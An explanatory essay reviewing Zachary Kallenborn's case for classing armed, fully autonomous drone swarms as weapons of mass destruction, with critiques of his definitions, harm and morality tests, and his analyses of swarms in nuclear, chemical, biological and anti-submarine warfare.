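# Zachary Kallenborn on drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction

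## Kallenborn's work and what he means by a drone swarm

Zachary Kallenborn is a policy analyst who writes on drones, autonomous weapons, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction (WMD), a category that traditionally covers nuclear, chemical and biological arms. He is best known for arguing that the category should also include drone swarms that carry weapons, move by themselves and pick their own targets. He made the case in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020), a study for the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies. Interest in the technology has since spread, and in *A Plague on the Horizon* (2024) Kallenborn listed eleven states developing swarm programmes, including the United States, China, Russia, Israel, India and South Africa.

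Kallenborn studied chemical and biological weapons before coming to drone swarms by coincidence. A talk on cybersecurity at the University of Puget Sound drew him into international relations, and he then interned on chemical and biological warfare at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, according to George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023). He spent eight years in security consulting, including time as a senior consultant at the risk consultancy ABS Group. The most recent biography, Lawfare's *Zachary Kallenborn*, describes him as a doctoral student in war studies at King's College London, working on how people analyse and manage risk. He is also affiliated with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, George Mason University's Schar School of Policy and Government,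 and the National Institute for Deterrence Studies. He is no longer affiliated with START, a US research consortium on terrorism, though older biographies such as CSIS's *Zachary Kallenborn* still list it.

### What makes a swarm

Kallenborn uses "drone" for any unmanned platform, whether it flies, sails, drives or orbits. He defines a drone swarm as several such platforms that share an objective and autonomously change their behaviour based on communication with one another. If a swarm loses a few members, for example, the rest can close the gap without an order from anyone. The drones can be miles apart and of different kinds. Kallenborn worked out this definition with the nonproliferation scholar Philipp Bleek and reused it in the 2020 study. His 2024 brief defines a swarm more loosely as "multiple unmanned systems capable of coordinating their actions to accomplish shared objectives",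 but still treats communication as part of the definition.

Two displays show the difference between a true swarm and a large group of drones. In October 2016 the US Defense Department released 103 small Perdix drones from three fighter jets over California. (It announced the test in January 2017, the date Kallenborn gives.) He counts Perdix as a true swarm because the drones made decisions collectively, with no human steering each one. Intel's *Record Breaking Drones Kick Off PyeongChang 2018* counts 1,218 drones in the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, where they formed the Olympic rings and a snowboarder. Those drones followed a choreography that people had programmed beforehand and did not communicate with each other. Kallenborn's main text nevertheless offers the Olympic show as an example of what connected drones can do, and only an endnote explains that it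 was not a swarm. He also credits China with a thousand-drone swarm at an air show, without evidence that those drones exchanged any information.

The arms-control researcher Maaike Verbruggen uses a stricter definition. In *Drone swarms* (2021), she argued that a true swarm must respond to its environment as a collective, and that no existing system, including Perdix, did so. The displays up to then were "proto-swarms" at best, though she conceded that the boundary is not always clear. Much of this disagreement is about the threshold. Kallenborn can say that swarms exist today because his definition includes even a handful of drones that divide up a search area among themselves. But these are very different from the massive armed swarms that worry him, so evidence about them is only weak evidence about the larger ones.

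Press reports often use "swarm" for any large number of drones. Kallenborn uses "drones en masse" for many drones used at once without autonomous communication among them. People direct these drones in real time or program them in advance. His example is a January 2018 attack in which 13 drones made of plywood and tape carried bombs to two Russian bases in Syria. Human attention limits how many drones a group of operators can coordinate, and the limit is much lower when the drones do none of the coordinating themselves. Drones en masse are easier to assemble because off-the-shelf machines are good enough. Making drones communicate and adapt is a serious technical problem, especially for terrorist groups. Jamming signals between drones doesn't work against drones en masse, since they send each other none, but a defender can still attack the link to the operator.

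Swarming as a tactic is distinct from a drone swarm and far older than drones. In a 2000 RAND Corporation study that Kallenborn draws on, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt described it as coordinated strikes from all directions, with repeated pulses of force or fire, and traced it back to the Mongol horse archers. Drone swarms suit the tactic well because their members can scatter and concentrate quickly, but drones can form a swarm without using it, for example to listen for submarines.

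### Size, roles and human control

The drones themselves are proven technology, so Kallenborn sees the amount of information they must exchange, which grows as drones join, as the main limit on a swarm's size. He expects better computing to keep raising that limit. A larger swarm can usually do more, but the best size depends on the mission.

Swarms also differ in their make-up. Most swarms so far, including Perdix, have consisted of identical aircraft. Others mix platforms. Torch-X, from the Israeli company Elbit Systems, combines ground and aerial vehicles. Kallenborn compares a future mixed swarm to a box of Legos from which a commander assembles whatever the task requires.

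A swarm that mixes different types of drone can divide tasks among them. The 2020 study names four roles (attack, sensing, communications and dummy drones). In a 2021 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn renamed the dummies "decoys" and added a fifth role, the mothership. Attack drones carry the payload, which can be a gun, a missile, a jammer or, for a state willing to break the law, a chemical agent. Sensor drones spread out to find and report targets and threats. Communication drones relay signals, boost them under jamming, or provide a second route when the first one fails. Decoys carry little or nothing and draw fire away from more valuable targets. More sophisticated decoys imitate manned aircraft, much as Israel used drones in the 1973 war to get Egyptian air defences to switch on their radars and shoot at the wrong targets. Motherships transport and recharge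 the other drones, but they also give the enemy a single target whose loss may disable the whole swarm. A single drone can fill several of these roles.

The last variable is how much people decide. A group of drones can still be a swarm by definition if a human approves every shot. Other arrangements fall between that and full autonomy. Verbruggen describes a US test in December 2020 in which two networked weapons chose among moves from a playbook that people had written in advance, and bombed the wrong target.

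Kallenborn thinks that swarms move towards the autonomous end of this range as they grow. The first reason given in the 2020 study is the operator's workload, which falls when drones handle functions such as keeping their distance and dodging obstacles themselves. More drones mean more sensor feeds, and mixed swarms demand still more attention because someone has to send one drone to search and another to strike. Even an operator who only decides when to fire must follow a distant area through many sensors and keep track of each attack drone. More operators would help, but they would add to the cost of a weapon whose appeal lies largely in being cheap, and a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands of drones could not have one operator for each attack drone. In combat, waiting for a human answer also gives the enemy time to move or shoot first, and an enemy who kills the operator disables the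 swarm. Kallenborn quotes General John Murray of the US Army Futures Command, who said, "There is no human who will be able to keep up with that."

This argument is more convincing for movement than for the choice of targets. No one can steer ten thousand drones by hand, but a commander might approve a list of targets, or all military targets within a defined area, once before launch and leave the details to the swarm. Kallenborn doesn't say how many drones would be too many for humans to control, and in 2020 he proposed that researchers find out. His claim has still become stronger, from saying in 2020 that a truly massive swarm was "likely" to need autonomous targeting to saying in 2024 that large swarms "must necessarily be autonomous". However, the 2024 passage still gives humans oversight and high-level command, so the swarms it describes are not fully autonomous.

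### Dependence on information

Jamming is another reason to make swarms autonomous. Kallenborn discussed the problem in *InfoSwarms* (2022), an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, where he called swarms "fundamentally information-dependent weapons" and examined their vulnerability to electronic, cyber, space and psychological warfare.

A single drone usually depends on one link, to its operator. A swarm also has links among its drones, which make it a swarm. Kallenborn explained in an interview about the article that if a defender breaks these links, the notion of a swarm stops being meaningful, because only separate drones are left, each able to do only what it can alone. A swarm directed by one leader has an obvious weak point, whereas a decentralised network can route messages around a break. Jamming, which can break the links between drones, is the defence a swarm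 is most likely to meet. The Modern War Institute's *From Electronic Warfare to Cyber and Beyond* (2022), which Kallenborn drew from the longer article, reports that more than 70 percent of counter-drone systems include it.

False data can do more damage than missing data. Many swarms rely on satellite navigation, and an enemy can imitate its signals. Iran claimed to have landed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone this way in 2011. US officials said that its operators had lost control of it. Kallenborn reported this denial in 2022, but in 2024 he left it out and presented Iran's account as fact. An enemy might also corrupt the images used to train a vision system to recognise objects, which is called data poisoning, or use decoys and camouflage to cause mistakes in the field. Such mistakes can spread through a swarm. Kallenborn warns that if one drone mistakes a school bus for a tank and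 attacks, others may follow. Even if every sensor reading is accurate, the swarm could draw a false conclusion from the combined data.

A cyberattack can target the same functions through the software. An intruder could interfere with the controllers that run the motors, or with the algorithm that assigns tasks to each drone. In the worst case Kallenborn raises, an enemy takes over the swarm and turns it on its owner.

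Swarms are vulnerable to information warfare but can also be used for it. Some drones might carry jammers to blind a defender or break up a rival swarm while others attack, and a wide network of sensor drones can gather intelligence. Kallenborn thinks swarms are least useful for psychological warfare, and he finds it hard to imagine them dropping leaflets. But they are a good subject for disinformation, because a government accused of using an autonomous weapon would struggle to clear itself without publishing its code, which may well be secret and which few people could read anyway.

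Greater autonomy reduces some of these weaknesses and worsens others. A swarm that needs no orders can operate even if its operator's signal is blocked, and drones that navigate by camera don't need satellites. But more decisions then depend on software that an enemy can deceive or break into, and the links among the drones remain exposed because a swarm cannot work without them.

### Full autonomy and AFADS

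Kallenborn's *In Defense of 'WMD'* (2020) defines a "fully autonomous" system as one that is both self-mobile and self-targeting. This is narrower than the common use of "autonomous", which covers anything from a drone that holds its altitude to a machine that decides whom to kill. Some systems meet only one of his conditions. He classes South Korea's SGR-A1, a gun turret in the demilitarised zone on the border with the North, as self-targeting, but it cannot move itself. A Perdix drone moves by itself but is unarmed.

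An armed, fully autonomous drone swarm, or AFADS, has three properties: its members communicate in pursuit of a common objective, at least some of them carry weapons, and no human directs its movement or its choice of targets. The 2020 study classes only this kind of swarm as a WMD. The definition sets no minimum size, so a swarm can meet it without being dangerous enough to deserve the classification. Kallenborn accepts that a swarm with a single armed drone would technically qualify, although it could hardly cause mass casualties. He has not always limited the WMD label to AFADS. The abstract of *Swarming Drones*, his chapter in a handbook on drone warfare, calls drone swarms "new weapons of mass destruction" without qualification, whereas the 2020 study says that swarms as a class are not WMDs.

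### Competing definitions of WMD

Whether an AFADS can be a WMD depends on what the term means, and governments have never settled that. Kallenborn reports that Seth Carus, of the US National Defense University, found 20 definitions within the US government alone, in six groups:

| Definition of WMD | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons (NBC) | Type |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) | Type |
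| CBRN weapons and high explosives (CBRNE) | Type |
| CBRN weapons that cause massive destruction or many deaths | Type and effect |
| Any weapons that cause massive destruction or many deaths | Effect |
| Weapons of mass destruction or "effect", possibly including means of disruption such as cyberattack | Effect |

Carus (2012), in *Defining "Weapons of Mass Destruction"*, counts more than 40 definitions with some official or semi-official standing, most of them variations on five. Kallenborn's total may be lower because it covers only the US government, but that would not explain his sixth group.

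Kallenborn finds both bases unsatisfactory. A list of weapon types is easy to apply, which is why he often writes "CBRN" himself, but it gives no reason to include or exclude a new weapon. It also groups very unequal things, since an acid attack by one person and a state's chemical arsenal both count as chemical. Definitions by effect are too broad, because they include large conventional bombs, the airliners used in the attacks of September 11, 2001, and arguably any chemical plant whose gases could kill a town's residents.

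Carus prefers the United Nations definition, which covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, along with future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". Kallenborn wrongly dates this text to 1946 and attributes it to the General Assembly. The UN Commission for Conventional Armaments adopted it in 1948 to define which weapons fell outside its remit. The Assembly did call in January 1946 for the elimination of atomic weapons and other major weapons "adaptable to mass destruction".

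Kallenborn rejects the UN definition as too loose, even though its clause on future weapons seems to cover a case like the AFADS. He points out that chemical and biological weapons can be tiny. An assassin killed the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov with a single pellet of ricin, and if any weapon with a comparable effect is a WMD, handguns qualify. This is his weakest objection, because he answers it himself a few pages later. When he considers swarms too small to do much harm, he sets them aside because almost every traditional WMD can also be reduced to a trivial size. By the same reasoning, one poisoned pellet does not count against the UN's category of chemical and biological weapons. After rejecting the available definitions, he asks why governments and scholars separate WMDs from conventional weapons.

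## The 2020 proposal to class autonomous armed swarms as WMD

The 2020 study opens with *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional video released in 2017 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from advanced technology, which made it with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. In the video, a salesman shows off tiny drones that use face recognition to find and kill chosen people, and says that $25 million buys enough to "kill half a city". Drones then attack members of parliament and student activists. In *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence* (2023), the media scholar Jutta Weber welcomed the film because it replaced Hollywood's conscious, evil machine with ordinary software that hunts people by criteria its programmers have set. Russell said the film was about how autonomous weapons turn into WMD automatically, "because you can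 launch as many as you want", and Kallenborn asked whether he was right.

Governments have dedicated bodies for dealing with WMD, such as the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Kallenborn found three reasons for treating WMD separately from other weapons, and he turned each into a test of whether a weapon counts as WMD. WMD do far more harm than other weapons, they raise moral objections because their users cannot spare civilians, and they hurt people by unusual means such as disease or radiation.

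| Test | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Drone swarms in general | AFADS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree of harm: can it cause mass casualties? | Yes | Yes, if large and well armed | Yes, if large and well armed |
| Morality: is it unable to spare civilians? | Yes | No, because a human can choose the targets | Yes, in the near term |
| Method of action: does it harm by unusual means? | Yes | No | No |

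No swarm passes the method-of-action test, because drones deliver ordinary bullets and explosives. (A swarm could carry a chemical agent, but then the agent would be the WMD.) This matters in practice because much of WMD agencies' work is developing detectors, protective suits and vaccines, which are no use against a drone. Kallenborn accepts that an organisation with that job has no reason to take on swarms, but one that works to prevent mass-casualty terrorism does.

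Kallenborn gives no rule for combining the tests, so it is unclear why meeting two of the three should be enough. The best precedent is the radiological weapon, which many official lists include even though, by his account, it cannot easily cause mass casualties. But he also thinks radiological weapons are better described as weapons of mass disruption, which makes them an awkward precedent for classing anything else as WMD.

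### Harm that grows with numbers

Kallenborn argues that a swarm can exceed any casualty threshold for mass destruction if someone adds enough drones. His example is 10,000 drones with large bombs and missiles. In a shorter version of the argument for the Modern War Institute, he cited Intel's rapid increase from 100 drones flown at once in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, and wrote that 2,018 drones with bombs could certainly inflict mass casualties. They could, but Intel's Olympic drones were not a swarm, so that increase is weak evidence of how far a swarm can grow. He also found no case of anyone using a true swarm against soldiers or civilians, so he had no record of harm to measure.

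One objection is that any weapon causes mass harm in sufficient number, yet nobody calls rifles WMD. Kallenborn replies that many factors limit the size and impact of conventional weapons, while few limit a swarm. Russell's remark suggests a better reply, which is that ten thousand rifles need ten thousand people willing to fire them and an autonomous swarm does not. But this reply does not cover landmines. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that landmines count as autonomous weapons under the usual definition. An army can lay as many as it likes, and a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. Landmines thus seem to pass both of the tests that AFADS pass, yet most states banned the anti-personnel kind through a separate treaty, without calling it a WMD. Kallenborn could answer that mines stay where someone puts them and do not coordinate. Those differences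 are real, but neither is among his three tests.

*In Defense of 'WMD'* suggests a rough minimum of 1,000 drones, each with the explosive of one M67 hand grenade. Kallenborn called this baseline a heuristic and asked for modelling to replace it. A thousand grenades hold less explosive than one large aircraft bomb, so the baseline must rest on how many charges the swarm can aim separately, each at a different person or vehicle, rather than on total explosive power. The harm test therefore assumes that drones are good at finding people, while the morality test assumes they are bad at identifying which people they may attack. Both can be true only if finding a target is much easier than judging whether it may be attacked.

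The 2020 study also proposes a "swarm score" to decide when an AFADS becomes a WMD. It would combine the number of armed drones with the type and size of their munitions, much like the firepower scores used in war games. The score would leave out the enemy's defences so that states could compare swarms with one another. Kallenborn did not set a threshold. If the score depended mostly on munitions, his own baseline would score low, so the number of drones would need a heavy weighting. He concedes that an adversary might evade a treaty limit of 1,000 drones by building a swarm of 999, but thinks the limit would still be worth having if it made swarms of 10,000 less likely.

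Others doubt that anyone would build swarms on this scale. In a chapter on military AI and global catastrophic risk, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke argued that production limits and cost make swarms a worse option than the WMD that states already have. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. That forecast is badly out of date, since Ukraine alone built nearly 2 million drones in 2024, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. On cost, the chapter quotes an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that an attack causing 100,000 casualties might cost $40 million in drones and delivery, if the drones cost $100 each. Estimates for a single North Korean nuclear warhead run from $18 million to $53 million. On these figures, Maas and colleagues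 judge swarms less cost-effective than most existing WMD, though not dramatically so.

They also used a much higher threshold than Kallenborn, asking whether swarms could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world. Neither the Hiroshima nor the Nagasaki bomb did that. A weapon can fall well short of that threshold and still be a WMD, and they accept that swarms could in principle cause mass casualties in cities. Kallenborn doesn't claim that swarms match large nuclear weapons. The abstract of a later talk, START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, compares them to chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons, and potentially low-yield nuclear weapons.

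Coordination is now a stronger reason for doubt than production. Factories can evidently make tens of thousands of drones, but it is still unclear whether anyone can make that many work together in combat. CSIS found that swarming in Ukraine was still limited to small experiments, and only 10,000 of the drones that Ukrainian forces began buying in 2024 had AI enhancements.

### Telling soldiers from civilians

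AFADS differ from other swarms on the moral test. Gas and germs drift on the wind, and a nuclear blast is too large to confine to soldiers. A swarm whose operator picks the targets doesn't have this problem, and Kallenborn sees it as morally no different from any other long-range munition. An AFADS has to rely on software, which must tell a rifle from a rake and then judge whether the person holding the rifle is a fighter. That person may be a farmer, and guerrillas may wear nothing that marks them as fighters. The software must also distinguish soldiers too badly hurt to fight, whom the law protects, from wounded soldiers who are still aiming a weapon.

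An autonomous weapon's errors are more dangerous if it can move. South Korea can be fairly sure that its border turret will not shoot civilians, because few enter the demilitarised zone and the turret cannot leave it. Kallenborn imagines a similar gun on the Antarctic sea ice, which would threaten almost nobody if it stayed in place but could reach a research station if it had wheels. He accepts that some cases are easier, since warships look different from civilian ships and have nothing to hide behind on the open ocean, and a swarm might fight only other drones.

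These exceptions suggest that the failure to discriminate depends on the software and the setting, whereas better software would not stop gas from drifting. The 2020 study accepts this, saying AFADS will be indiscriminate "in the near term", but Kallenborn's two shorter articles from the same year call them "inherently" unable to discriminate. The study's version is easier to defend, but it makes the WMD classification provisional.

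The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks that machines could eventually discriminate better than soldiers. Kallenborn lists six of his arguments: robots can hold their fire because they are expendable, may have better sensors, feel no fear or anger, are less prone to see what they expect, combine information faster, and could report crimes by the humans beside them. Kallenborn replies that freedom from emotion and bias helps only once machines have near-human judgement, and that reporting crimes matters only in mixed teams of humans and robots. He also says that robots are too valuable to be much more cautious than people, which is hard to reconcile with his argument, which depends on drones being cheap enough to lose in large numbers. He accepts Arkin's main point that future technology may reduce the problem, but counters him with another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, who wrote in 2012 that "some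 limited sensory and visual discrimination" in narrow circumstances might arrive within 50 years.

Some of the technology arrived much sooner, on Ukrainian drones. CSIS reports that their AI modules lock on to targets from an average of 1 km away in combat, and that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. One Ukrainian system, ZIR, can distinguish between infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. Bad weather, decoys and dense cities still cause problems, and humans still decide whether to attack.

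In laboratory tests, vehicle recognition can become much less accurate in unfamiliar scenes. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a 2026 paper on radar images, reports 96.8 percent accuracy on scenes from the training data and 22.8 percent on new scenes. The network relied partly on the background. With the vehicle removed from the image, it still named the right one of 40 classes 63.3 percent of the time under standard conditions. Naming one of 40 vehicles is harder than telling a tank from a car, so the drop overstates the danger to civilians, but a weapon that moves itself will keep meeting new scenes. Camouflage causes a different problem. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), vehicles under nets and branches mostly remained visible in close-up photographs, but similar types were hard to tell apart.

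Such tests measure whether a machine can find or name an object, not whether an attack on it would be lawful. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026), for example, grouped cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single "vehicle" class to evaluate models trained on civilian images. A model could therefore get a perfect score on this test without distinguishing a bus from a tank.

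The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains why the second question is harder in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). It observes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, which are military by nature, and mostly where there are no civilians. But a house or a lorry may become a lawful target only through how someone uses it, and a person's status can change moments before a strike. A general profile of shapes, heat or movement is poorly suited to such cases. The ICRC says that because the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, commanders must assess every possible strike in advance and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine.

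Kallenborn's claim is too broad if it covers a swarm that attacks warships on an empty sea, but it holds up well for a swarm that hunts people in a town. The research institute GIGA (2026) goes further, stating that autonomous weapons already in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants in cities. At least for Ukraine, this is in tension with CSIS's finding that humans still decide whether to attack, which makes it hard to blame errors there on full autonomy.

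If AFADS could reliably tell civilians from combatants, they would no longer meet the moral test, even though they could kill just as many people and a government could still aim them at civilians on purpose. The drones in *Slaughterbots* are frightening because they identify their victims so accurately. Kallenborn himself warns that states might use AFADS for genocide by having them recognise visible ethnic features. His moral test doesn't capture this danger, because it depends only on whether a weapon can spare civilians, not on whether its owner wants to.

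### Swarms in the roles of WMD

Kallenborn separately asked how well swarms could serve the purposes for which states and terrorists have wanted WMD. He judged swarms on their capacity for harm, the defences against them, their stealth, and how long they can remain a threat.

Kallenborn rates swarms highly as mass-casualty weapons, above all against infantry and crowds of civilians, who have little protection from the air. He rates them poorly for strategic deterrence, which means threatening enough damage to keep an enemy from acting, because a deterrent has to be reliable and defences against drones are plentiful. He cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market by the end of 2019, besides ordinary air defences. Nuclear weapons deter far better, but chemical and biological weapons don't deter well either, so a poor rating is not much reason to exclude swarms from the WMD category.

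The other two roles depend on circumstances. Swarms could help deny an enemy access to an area, but batteries and weather limit how long they can stay, and a swarm probably lasts only as long as its least durable member. For assassination, a single drone is usually the better choice, since a swarm is noisy, easy to see and likely to leave wreckage that identifies its owner. A government that doesn't mind being identified, or a terrorist group that wants attention, might still use a swarm.

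### What the label would change

The most direct legal effect concerns the Seabed Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty, which forbid states to place nuclear weapons "and other weapons of mass destruction" on the ocean floor or on celestial bodies. Neither treaty defines the term. Kallenborn argues that if AFADS are WMD, both treaties apply to them. They would apply only if the member states accepted the classification, which is presumably why his first recommendation is for the United States and other governments to declare it officially. States might instead rely on the UN definition, in which case only his harm test would matter, not the swarms' inability to discriminate. Even if the treaties applied, they would restrict few of the swarms that worry him, because most would not be on the seabed or in space.

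UN Resolution 1540 has a wider reach. It obliges states to keep WMD from terrorists and other non-state actors, but it covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, so classifying AFADS as WMD would not be enough to include them. Kallenborn proposes extending it to ready-made AFADS and to the software that lets drones cooperate and choose targets. The resolution is a decision of the UN Security Council, not a treaty as he calls it, so the Council could amend it without waiting for each state to ratify the change. Enforcing the change would be harder, because open-source software for controlling several drones at once is already available.

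He also expects the label to affect decisions about going to war. In a *Washington Post* poll from December 2012, 17 percent of respondents wanted the United States to get involved militarily in Syria. Support rose to 63 percent if the Syrian government used chemical weapons on its own people, and to 70 percent if it lost control of them. Kallenborn takes this as evidence that the use of WMD transforms public support for intervention. But the pollsters asked specifically about chemical weapons, so the poll doesn't show how Americans would react to an explosive drone that officials had decided to call a WMD. Governments have not followed a fixed rule either. Barack Obama drew a "red line" over chemical weapons in Syria and then did not strike, while Donald Trump did in 2017 and 2018. Kallenborn doesn't want the label to trigger intervention automatically. He suggests that an attack on civilians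 by 10,000 drones might merit intervention, but that a two-drone attack on a military base during a war probably would not.

Some scholars would rather drop the term "WMD" because they think it is vague and open to political abuse. They argue that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it made suspected chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones. Kallenborn concedes the vagueness but thinks "CBRN" and the other alternatives are no better. He answers the charge of abuse with the Syria poll, which shows that the words "chemical weapons" are enough to shift opinion without the term "WMD". This is a fair reply, but it weakens his other use of the poll, because a label that adds so little to public alarm about gas may not add much to alarm about drones.

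He also points to the success of arms control for WMD. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, whereas 32 states, including the United States, Russia and China, had not joined the landmine treaty when he wrote. However, each of those WMD treaties covers one kind of weapon, so their success is a better argument for a treaty on autonomous swarms than for adding swarms to a general category.

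In *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024), the Mexican lawyer Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez made a legal case for the classification. She started from the UN definition, but it doesn't say what sets WMD apart, so she turned to two dissenting opinions from the International Court of Justice. One judge had condemned nuclear weapons for their power to "kill millions" in a single use, and the other had held that the effects of WMD cannot be confined to military targets. She argued that swarms can be made large enough to meet any threshold of destruction, and that large swarms are indiscriminate and disproportionate because no operator could meaningfully control thousands of drones. She added that using any WMD would meet the contextual requirements for crimes against humanity, which can apply in peacetime, when the laws of war do not.

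Her category is broader than Kallenborn's, because she treats all drone swarms as groups of autonomous weapons rather than singling out the fully autonomous ones. Some of the legal support is weak. Dissenting opinions are not rulings of the court, and swarms are unlikely to meet a standard of millions of deaths soon. The argument about crimes against humanity is also too broad, since such a crime requires an attack directed against civilians, which depends on how the attacker uses the weapon. Viveros Álvarez is more persuasive on stigma. She thinks the name alone could deter states from using swarms, even if it brought no immediate restriction, and could help build support for a binding treaty. Maas and colleagues report that campaigners against autonomous weapons have increasingly adopted the WMD framing.

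An indiscriminate swarm would be illegal even without the WMD label. The laws of war already prohibit weapons that their users cannot reliably direct at a specific military objective, as the ICRC notes, and this rule applies to autonomous weapons of any size.

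## Nuclear forces, chemical and biological weapons, and terrorism

Before Kallenborn proposed treating some swarms as WMD, he and Philipp Bleek studied whether swarms would make CBRN weapons easier to use or easier to stop. They published a long analysis in *Swarming Destruction*, a *Nonproliferation Review* article, and a shorter one in *Drones of Mass Destruction*, on War on the Rocks. They thought swarms would help both attackers and defenders with nuclear weapons, and were unsure who would gain more. For chemical and biological weapons, they expected attackers to gain far more than defenders.

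A swarm can help a nuclear attacker without carrying a warhead. Its drones can look for air and missile defences, then destroy or distract them so that bombers or missiles get through. The drones can also locate targets more precisely, which matters most in strikes on an enemy's military forces, since cities are easy to find.

Kallenborn and Bleek imagine a defender using 100,000 cheap drones to form a dome over an important site, so that an incoming missile would probably hit one however fast it flew. They concede that a light drone might not damage a warhead or push it off course. The drones would also have to be in the air at the right moment, which would be difficult with small batteries. Using drones as airborne mines against low-flying bombers is more plausible, because there is less airspace to fill and even a small drone can badly damage a wing.

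Kallenborn and Bleek expect drone swarms to matter more for defending against nuclear weapons than for delivering them. Nuclear weapons already do so much damage that better delivery changes little, whereas a reliable way to stop them would change a great deal. A state that expects its weapons to fail may build more of them or act more aggressively in a crisis. But Kallenborn and Bleek count anything that keeps a warhead from arriving as defence, including an attack on the submarine that carries it, and a state planning to strike first would want that ability too.

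### Chemical and biological weapons

Armies lost interest in chemical and biological weapons partly because they are unreliable, since weather can spoil an attack and protective gear can defeat it. Kallenborn and Bleek think that drones that sense their surroundings and share what they find could make attacks more reliable and selective. The drones could also coordinate chemical and conventional strikes more closely than current delivery systems can.

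Better control could also weaken the moral objection. In 1968, wind carried nerve agent from a US Army test site in Utah to nearby farmland, where it killed thousands of sheep. The public reaction helped prompt the review in which President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. If an army could promise to hit only soldiers, some of that opposition might fade. Kallenborn repeated this worry in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), where he said that the existing norms already seemed to be fraying.

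Russell also attributed Nixon's decision to an argument made by biologists, and later by Henry Kissinger, that biological weapons were cheap, would spread quickly, and would end up in the hands of enemies who would use them on American civilians. Better control over the weapons does not answer that argument. Kallenborn's scenario is also hard to reconcile with his claim that autonomous drones cannot tell soldiers from civilians. A drone that mistakes civilians for soldiers when it fires bullets will do the same when it releases a chemical weapon. Unless a person chooses the targets, a swarm would give its users more control over where the agent goes but not over whom it harms.

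Swarms could also help against these weapons. After a war, they could search for undeclared chemical and biological facilities, and in peacetime they could watch borders for smuggling. Drones with different types of detector could check one another's readings to reduce false alarms. After an attack, they could map the contaminated area for rescuers and help clean it up without exposing anyone. Kallenborn and Bleek rate these uses as less significant than the help swarms could give attackers, because chemical and biological attacks are rare and nobody yet knew whether reliable detectors would fit on small drones.

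Because of this imbalance, they recommend that the US Commerce Department restrict exports of swarming technology, especially any that would improve chemical or biological delivery, and that the Defense Department study how adversaries might use it. They also want the Department of Homeland Security to fund research on detection and decontamination, and the State Department to review whether existing agreements are adequate. One of these agreements is the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control arrangement that covers individual drones but was not written for swarms.

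### Hunting missile submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal for an enemy to find. As long as some would survive a surprise attack and fire back, an enemy gains little by attacking first. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) describes the ability to retaliate as a "vital insurance policy". Russia and China could also retaliate with mobile missiles hidden on land. The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads at sea than either country.

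Kallenborn and Bleek imagine underwater, surface and aerial drones searching the ocean together and drawing on wider sensor networks. The drones might find a submarine, follow it, report its position or attack it. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* makes a similar case, adding that AI could combine sonar, magnetic and other readings, and that unmanned vessels are cheap and can stay at sea for long periods. In a 2024 article for the Modern War Institute, Kallenborn wrote that such swarms might create opportunities for "decapitation strikes". That term usually means attacks on a country's leaders, but the danger here is a disarming strike, which would destroy its nuclear weapons.

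To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to find nearly every enemy submarine and track them all until the order to attack, because even one surviving submarine could destroy many cities.

In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) doubts that anyone will manage this within the next 20 years. Modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other. Better software can pick out fainter signals, but a more sensitive detector also raises more false alarms, and an enemy can add decoys and jamming. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Finabel (2026) notes that passive sonar, which only listens, cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from others, and that active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound, tends to do even worse. A hunter could therefore waste its drones following the wrong submarine.

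WCAPS's *Could unmanned underwater vehicles undermine nuclear deterrence?* cites Jonathan Greenert, who led the US Navy until 2015, on two limits of these drones: their batteries last only a few hours, and data passes very slowly through water. Batteries have presumably improved since then, but even the Center for Maritime Strategy regards real-time data transmission in deep water as a distant prospect. A drone could instead surface to report or use an underwater relay station. Slow communication is a particular problem for Kallenborn because, by his definition, drones that cannot exchange information are not a swarm. Hundreds of drones reporting every few hours would be closer to a scattered field of sensors.

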